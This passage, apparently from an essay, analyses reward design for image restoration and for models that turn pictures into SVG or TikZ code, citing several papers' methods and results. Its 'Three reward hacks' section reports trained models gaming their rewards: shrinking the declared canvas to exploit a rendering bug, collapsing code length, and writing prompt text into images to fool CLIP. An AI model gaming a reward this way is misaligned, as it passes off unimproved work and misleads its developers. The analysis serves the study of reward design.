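| Grey spot at 0.3 | Never shows a sharp one | Never removes it completely | 0.21 |
| Random realistic picture | 21% of cases | 21% of cases | 0.42 |
| Always clean tissue | Never | 30% of cases | 0.30 |

The realistic picture looks clear but is wrong 42% of the time, and a viewer can't tell this from the picture. The grey spot never shows the tissue accurately, but it gives some sign of the uncertainty, so a doctor who sees it can order another scan. Someone could still mistake it for a real but faint lesion. A forensic examiner enlarging a blurred number plate faces a similar problem, because a crisp wrong digit could point to the wrong car.

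*Looks Too Good To Be True* (Cohen, Kligvasser and colleagues, 2024) calls realistic details that aren't in the original image "hallucinations", and analyses them as a drawback of realism. The paper measures uncertainty by entropy power, which describes how spread out a random quantity is and equals the variance for a bell curve. If U is the uncertainty about the original that remains once the damaged image is known, the error of a perfectly realistic restoration has an uncertainty of at least 2U.

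For perfect realism, Cohen and colleagues require the outputs for each damaged image to have the same distribution as its plausible originals, as in posterior sampling. The output and the original then each have uncertainty U, so by the entropy power inequality, the entropy power of their difference is at least 2U.

This standard of realism is stricter than the one used for the earlier tradeoff curves, which compared outputs and originals across all inputs together. In the earlier bell-curve example, dividing the noisy number by √2 met that looser standard but fails this one, because it always gives the same output for the same input.

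Cohen and colleagues also conclude that the tradeoff becomes more severe for images with more pixels, where a small gain in realism causes a dramatic rise in uncertainty. That conclusion depends on how one compares images of different sizes. Their bound multiplies U by a factor η, which depends on the gap P between outputs and originals only through P/d, where d is the number of dimensions. If P stays at 1, η rises from about 1.04 for one dimension to about 1.75 for 100, but the outputs must then match the originals more closely in each dimension. η does not change with image size if the gap per dimension stays the same.

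They tested the theory on methods that enlarge photographs or fill in missing regions. In their fill-in examples, the more realistic methods also produced more hallucinations and higher distortion. They suggest that practitioners sometimes put safety ahead of appearance. Zilberstein and colleagues likewise leave the right balance to each user.

Wang and Bovik point out that squared error also has practical advantages, since it needs no settings, errors from independent sources add up, and it is mathematically convenient to minimise. That convenience applies when a system adjusts pixels directly, so it didn't carry over to SPIRAL, which could change pixels only by painting strokes.

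The medical argument for fidelity is strong, but it doesn't apply to every hidden reference. Only one image of the scan is right, and the system lacks the information to identify it. When someone asks for a drawing of a seven, they would accept many drawings, and the system may already know everything it needs. A sharp seven with an unexpected crossbar isn't a hallucination, because there was no original seven to reproduce. The user would learn nothing useful about any uncertainty from an average of the possible sevens.

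Even for scans, a designer can produce a sharp image rather than a blurry one and flag the detail that may be invented. Cohen and colleagues describe existing methods that add a mask to a restored image, marking the regions where the restoration is least certain. A doctor could then see which parts of the sharp image to distrust.

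## Reports from training: models that write code for images

Someone turning a logo into editable code has the original to check the result against, unlike someone restoring a scan. Such code is usually written in SVG (Scalable Vector Graphics), which describes a picture as a list of shapes that a program called a renderer turns into pixels. In *Rendering-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Vector Graphics Generation*, Rodriguez, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained vision-language models to write SVG. They rendered each attempt and used its similarity to the target picture as the reward. Other groups now do the same for charts and scientific figures, and an earlier method called ViCT used a visual critic to match web-interface code to screenshots. Rodriguez and colleagues call their work the first use of online reinforcement learning to recover code from a picture. This is true only if the brush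 commands in SPIRAL don't count as code.

### Comparing pictures instead of programs

These models first learn from pairs of pictures and reference programs, and this stage gives no credit for a different program that works equally well. A red disc can be coded as a circle, an ellipse with equal radii or a closed path. A drawing of ten shapes that don't overlap has more than 3.6 million correct programs that differ only in the order of the shapes.

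Comparing the rendered pictures accepts all of them. If R(y) is the picture that program y draws, and g is the target picture, the reward is

r(y) = −d(R(y), g)

Every program that draws the target gets the maximum reward, 0. This is the same as basing the reward on distance to the nearest acceptable outcome, but the designer doesn't need to list the acceptable programs, because the renderer turns them all into the same picture.

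A reward should compare outputs in a form where all the valid ones look the same and the failures still look different. Comparing final answers does this for a mathematics problem, provided that a correct answer reached by a wrong derivation counts as valid. In the ten-pixel task, all the valid images had the same total brightness, but so did the grey row, which was a failure.

Rendering has a similar weakness when the designer wants editable code, because a program that draws the picture with thousands of slivers scores as well as one that uses a few simple shapes. In tests by Rodriguez and colleagues, the automatic tracing tool PyAutoTrace had a pixel error of 4.71, close to the 4.79 of their trained three-billion-parameter model. But its programs were on average almost 100,000 tokens (short pieces of text or code) longer than the references.

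In *Reinforcement Learning from Intermediate Renders for Image-to-Code Generation*, Kaduri, Feingold and colleagues (2026) trained a model to write TikZ, a language for scientific figures. The similarity of its pictures to the targets, measured with DreamSim, rose from 80.3 to 86.9, while a score for overlap with the reference code fell from 7.0 to 3.1. They expected the overlap to fall because this stage doesn't train the model to match any code. The programs also became about half as long, which can lower an overlap score by itself, and a second measure of code similarity improved slightly.

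### What the pixel term measures

The main term in the reward designed by Rodriguez and colleagues is a normalised squared distance. It first shifts and scales the pixel values of each picture so that they have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1:

r = clip(1 − (1/N)‖x̃ − g̃‖², −1, 1)

Here x̃ and g̃ are the normalised output and target, N is the number of pixel values, and clip keeps the result between −1 and 1. Multiplying out the square shows that the unclipped value is 2ρ − 1, where ρ is the correlation between the two sets of pixel values. The result is 1 for an exact copy and −1 for a picture with no correlation to the target.

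Correlation ignores overall brightness and contrast, so a copy with every colour mixed halfway to white gets the maximum score. That is fine for a badly exposed photograph but not for a company's logo. A blank picture has no variance, so the formula is undefined for it. Kaduri and colleagues, who use the same formula for SVG, give blank pictures a score of −1.

In the ten-pixel task with pixel 3 white as the reference, normalising the distance this way removes the blank image's advantage, but the nine valid variants also get −1. A row with pixel 3 and one other pixel white gets about 0.33, even though it fails the task.

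Rodriguez and colleagues combine this term with three others in a weighted sum. One applies the same distance to the outlines in each picture, after thickening and blurring them so that slightly misplaced outlines still overlap their targets. Another uses DreamSim, the distance fitted to people's choices between whole pictures. (The paper gives this term as 1 − 2 × similarity, which rewards a good match only if "similarity" means DreamSim's distance.) The last term rewards short code.

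### What the reward achieved

Supervised training used 1.7 million pairs of pictures and programs. Reinforcement learning then used only about 16,000 pictures, with 64 attempts at each. These are the results for the seven-billion-parameter model on 500 difficult pictures, where DINO is a similarity score from a vision network:

| Stage | Pixel error (lower is better) | DINO similarity (higher is better) |
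|---|---|---|
| General model | 23.10 | 78.00 |
| After supervised training | 8.60 | 93.00 |
| After reinforcement learning | 4.01 | 96.31 |

Reinforcement learning cut the remaining pixel error by more than half. The average excess length over the reference programs also fell, from about 2,800 tokens to about 250. At test time, the method generates five programs for each picture and keeps the one with the lowest pixel error. This is a fair use of a target the user has supplied, but the scores are for the best of five attempts.

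These gains are good evidence for using a fixed reward when the goal is to reproduce the target picture. Nobody had to train a discriminator or collect ratings. Pixel distance did not work for SPIRAL, which began with random strokes, and a better starting point probably explains much of why it worked here. When Rodriguez and colleagues skipped supervised training on SVG, reinforcement learning reduced the general model's error only to 14.23.

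They also tested different rewards on the three-billion-parameter model:

| Reward | Pixel error | DINO similarity |
|---|---|---|
| None (supervised training only) | 7.48 | 92.60 |
| Pixel distance | 4.77 | 95.85 |
| Pixel distance and outlines | 4.50 | 95.65 |
| DreamSim | 4.90 | 95.90 |
| All terms | 4.55 | 96.00 |

(The main results list the first error as 9.48, with the other scores unchanged, so one figure is probably a misprint.)

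Rodriguez and colleagues conclude that pixel distance alone favours exact reconstruction over similarity of meaning. Their results support this only weakly, because pixel distance alone produced 3.25 of the 3.40 points gained in DINO similarity, and DreamSim alone beat it by 0.05. The paper reports results for the full seven-billion-parameter training twice, and the two DINO scores differ by 0.19, which is more than DreamSim's lead. The DINO score also isn't fully independent of the reward, because DreamSim includes features from the DINO family of vision networks.

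The clearest conflict between pixel error and semantic similarity came from icons that the models hadn't trained on. For the larger model, reinforcement learning raised DINO similarity from 85.22 to 90.04 but also raised pixel error from 6.16 to 7.38. Rodriguez and colleagues point out that most of these icons are thin black lines on white, where a slightly misplaced line changes many pixels. This double penalty affects the evaluation of finished images as well as the reward.

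### Three reward hacks

Rodriguez and colleagues describe three cases in which training raised the reward without improving the pictures. In each case, the measurement has a bug if the reward would not have been high had the software calculated it as the designers intended. Otherwise, the designers left something out of the goal.

The model learned to exploit a bug in how the training software rendered images. An SVG program declares the size of its own coordinate frame, and the software used that size to set the resolution of the rendered picture. When the model declared a frame one unit wide and one unit high, the software shrank the target to match, which removed most of the detail that the output could have failed to reproduce. At a single pixel, the comparison would reduce to average colour, much like the total-brightness measure. Rendering every program at the target's size fixed the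 problem.

Code length collapsed because the reward was incompletely specified. The software counted the tokens correctly, but the reward favored shorter code without ensuring that the code still worked, so programs shrank until the model's output was unusable. The researchers tried giving −1 to any program less than half as long as the reference. They found it more stable to start the length term at a weight of 0.1 and raise it gradually. This changed the complete reward during training, although the image terms stayed fixed.

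In the third case, the model received a written description instead of a picture. Part of the reward came from CLIP, a network that scores how well a picture matches a text. The model learned to write the description into the picture as text, which CLIP scored highly. This reward was also an incomplete specification, because a picture can match the words without showing what they describe. The researchers removed such text before rendering and added a vision-language model as a judge. A filter like this has to be selective, since a drawing of a stop sign needs the word "stop".

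### Length brings the reference program back

A length term that uses the reference program reintroduces part of the comparison that rendering had avoided. For a reference of length L, Rodriguez and colleagues give a program of length ℓ

1 − (max(0, ℓ − L/2)/L)²

and limit the result to between −1 and 1. Liu, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *RefineSVG*, use a more tolerant rule. Their term gives full marks up to 1.5 times the reference length, then falls smoothly to 0 at three times the length.

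| Length relative to the reference | Rodriguez and colleagues | RefineSVG |
|---|---|---|
| One quarter | 1 | 1 |
| Half | 1 | 1 |
| Equal | 0.75 | 1 |
| One and a half times | 0 | 1 |
| Twice | −1 | 0.75 |
| Three times | −1 | 0 |

Under the first rule, even the reference program loses a quarter of a point, and a valid program twice its length gets the lowest score. The references come from code posted on GitHub, so their length partly reflects each author's habits. A longer program may also be easier to edit, for example if it draws each window of a house as a separate shape. RefineSVG multiplies its length term by 0.2, so doubling the length lowers the total reward by only 0.05.

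### Three systems from 2026

RefineSVG uses a reward that weights pixel error at 0.3, similarity between DINO features at 0.5 and length at 0.2. Liu and colleagues include the features because they consider pixel error too sensitive to small shifts that viewers barely notice. The model writes a draft, receives a rendering of it with a map of the errors, and writes a corrected version, which determines the reward.

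On 1,000 test pictures, the seven-billion-parameter version's DINO similarity rose from 0.773 after supervised training to 0.921 after reinforcement learning, and its squared error fell from 0.412 to 0.060. Reinforcement learning without the correction step reached 0.880 and 0.072, so the basic loop of rendering and scoring accounts for about 72% of the gain in similarity and 97% of the fall in error. Some of the improvement may come from the model learning to finish its programs. The average program was 8,910 tokens long after supervised training and 634 at the end, which suggests that many of the earlier programs ran on without completing the picture.

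RefineSVG's training reward and its main measure of meaning both use DINO features. In a test on the smaller model, moving weight from pixel error to DINO similarity raised the DINO score, as we would expect. RefineSVG doesn't report pixel error for the different weights in that test, so we can't tell whether it rose or by how much.

*Chart2SVG* (Cui, Chen and colleagues, 2026), by contrast, leaves similarity of meaning out of its reward. A shift that would be harmless in an icon can make a chart wrong. A bar drawn at 40 instead of 50 still looks like a bar, but it shows the wrong value. The image reward averages SSIM, a pixel score and the overlap between the non-background parts of the two images. The overlap measure matters because a blank page already matches most of a typical chart. A separate part of the reward checks that the code works and penalises excessive length.

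The results were mixed. On charts from one tool, the larger Chart2SVG model had a pixel score of 15.6 decibels, against 9.9 for Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. On charts from another tool, Plotly, it scored 6.6 against Gemini's 13.7, or about five times the squared error. Its foreground overlap on those charts was nevertheless higher (0.44 against 0.39). A wrong background colour could produce this pattern, since the overlap measure ignores the background. On real-world charts from outside its training data, Chart2SVG scored higher than Gemini, 14.2 to 12.9. The two models were trained differently, so these comparisons don't show how much the reward contributed.

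Kaduri and colleagues provide the best-controlled result. Their method, IR4RL, keeps the normalised pixel distance but applies it while the program is still incomplete:

1. After each drawing command, the software closes the unfinished program so that it can run.
2. It renders the partial picture and calculates its score, F.
3. It subtracts the score from before the command, which gives the command's contribution, Δ.
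4. Each token receives credit for later contributions, reduced by 10% for every token in between.
5. Training combines this credit with the usual reward for the finished picture.

The table shows results on illustrations for versions that started from the same four-billion-parameter model:

| Training | Pixel error | DINO similarity | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised only | 5.11 | 85.48 | 11,300 |
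| Reward for the final picture | 5.08 | 92.85 | 5,700 |
| Reward for each command | 2.27 | 95.89 | 3,500 |
| Both | 1.17 | 97.48 | 2,500 |

With a reward only at the end, pixel error hardly changed, even though the reward was a pixel distance. Scoring the partial pictures against the same target, with the same distance, reduced the error sharply. The problem with the final-picture reward must therefore have been that it guided the search poorly, as it did for SPIRAL, not that it favored the wrong picture. The programs also became much shorter even though the reward had no length term, so a designer may not need to compare code with a reference to discourage padding.

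The shared credit in step 4 helps when a useful command temporarily makes the picture worse, as good brush strokes sometimes do. Giving full credit for all later progress worked less well, presumably because that made it harder to tell which command had helped.

### Scores that don't carry over between papers

Kaduri and colleagues had to train their own final-picture version because the earlier systems of this kind weren't publicly available. Published scores are a poor substitute because they can differ between papers even for the same model. On MMSVGBench, Kaduri and colleagues report a DINO similarity of about 95 for OpenAI's GPT-5.2 on both icons and illustrations, while Liu and colleagues report 87 on a benchmark of the same name. That gap is larger than most of the differences between rewards in these papers. The prompts, rendering and selection of pictures may all differ.

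Baselines can differ widely even after similar training. Rodriguez et al. and Liu et al. both started from the same seven-billion-parameter model and trained it on at least 1.5 million examples from the same collection. After supervised training, one team reports a DINO similarity of 93 and the other 77, on different test pictures. We can't use the final scores to decide whose reward is better, because the baselines differ and each team chose its own tests and ran its competitors' models itself.

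Both of those teams rely on automatic measures for their main results, but Kaduri and colleagues also ran a study with people. Thirty participants made 1,500 choices about which of two pictures better matched a target. They preferred IR4RL to the version with only a final reward 74% of the time, and to Gemini 3 Flash 61% of the time. The question suits the task because the goal is to match the target. But the sample contained only 50 pictures, and the study didn't test whether anyone could edit the code.

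### Requests without a target picture

A request such as "a purple clipboard with yellow and orange accents" has no target picture, so the reward can't be based on resemblance to one. Rodriguez and colleagues tried CLIP, but it gave weak guidance because simple vector drawings look unlike the photographs it was trained on. They then asked a vision-language model whether the drawing resembled the description and, in a stricter version, whether it matched clearly, accurately and attractively. This kind of reward can accept any suitable clipboard. The eight-billion-parameter model that wrote the code had no image encoder, so it processed no images.

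After the model was trained on photo captions, its average accuracy score on such captions rose from 2.74 to 3.65 out of 5. A larger judge from the same family as the training judge gave these scores, and a judge of that size also contributed to the final reward. The researchers tuned the scoring instructions to agree with human preferences, but a model can still learn to exploit a judge's mistakes.

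On the photo captions, the automatic judge rated the trained model above Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, by 3.65 to 3.37, but Claude had the higher CLIP score, by 27.4 to 24.4. Rodriguez and colleagues consider CLIP unreliable for drawings in this style, which may explain the disagreement. The judge's scores may also be biased towards the kind of picture the trained model makes, because models from the judge's own family helped to train that model. Human ratings of the same drawings could distinguish between these explanations.

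Variety also matters when many pictures would satisfy a request. Rodriguez and colleagues switched off the KL penalty in all their training, which makes sense for copying a target image but could reduce variety on open requests. Their measures also score each drawing separately, so a model that drew the same purple clipboard for every user would not score any lower for the repetition.
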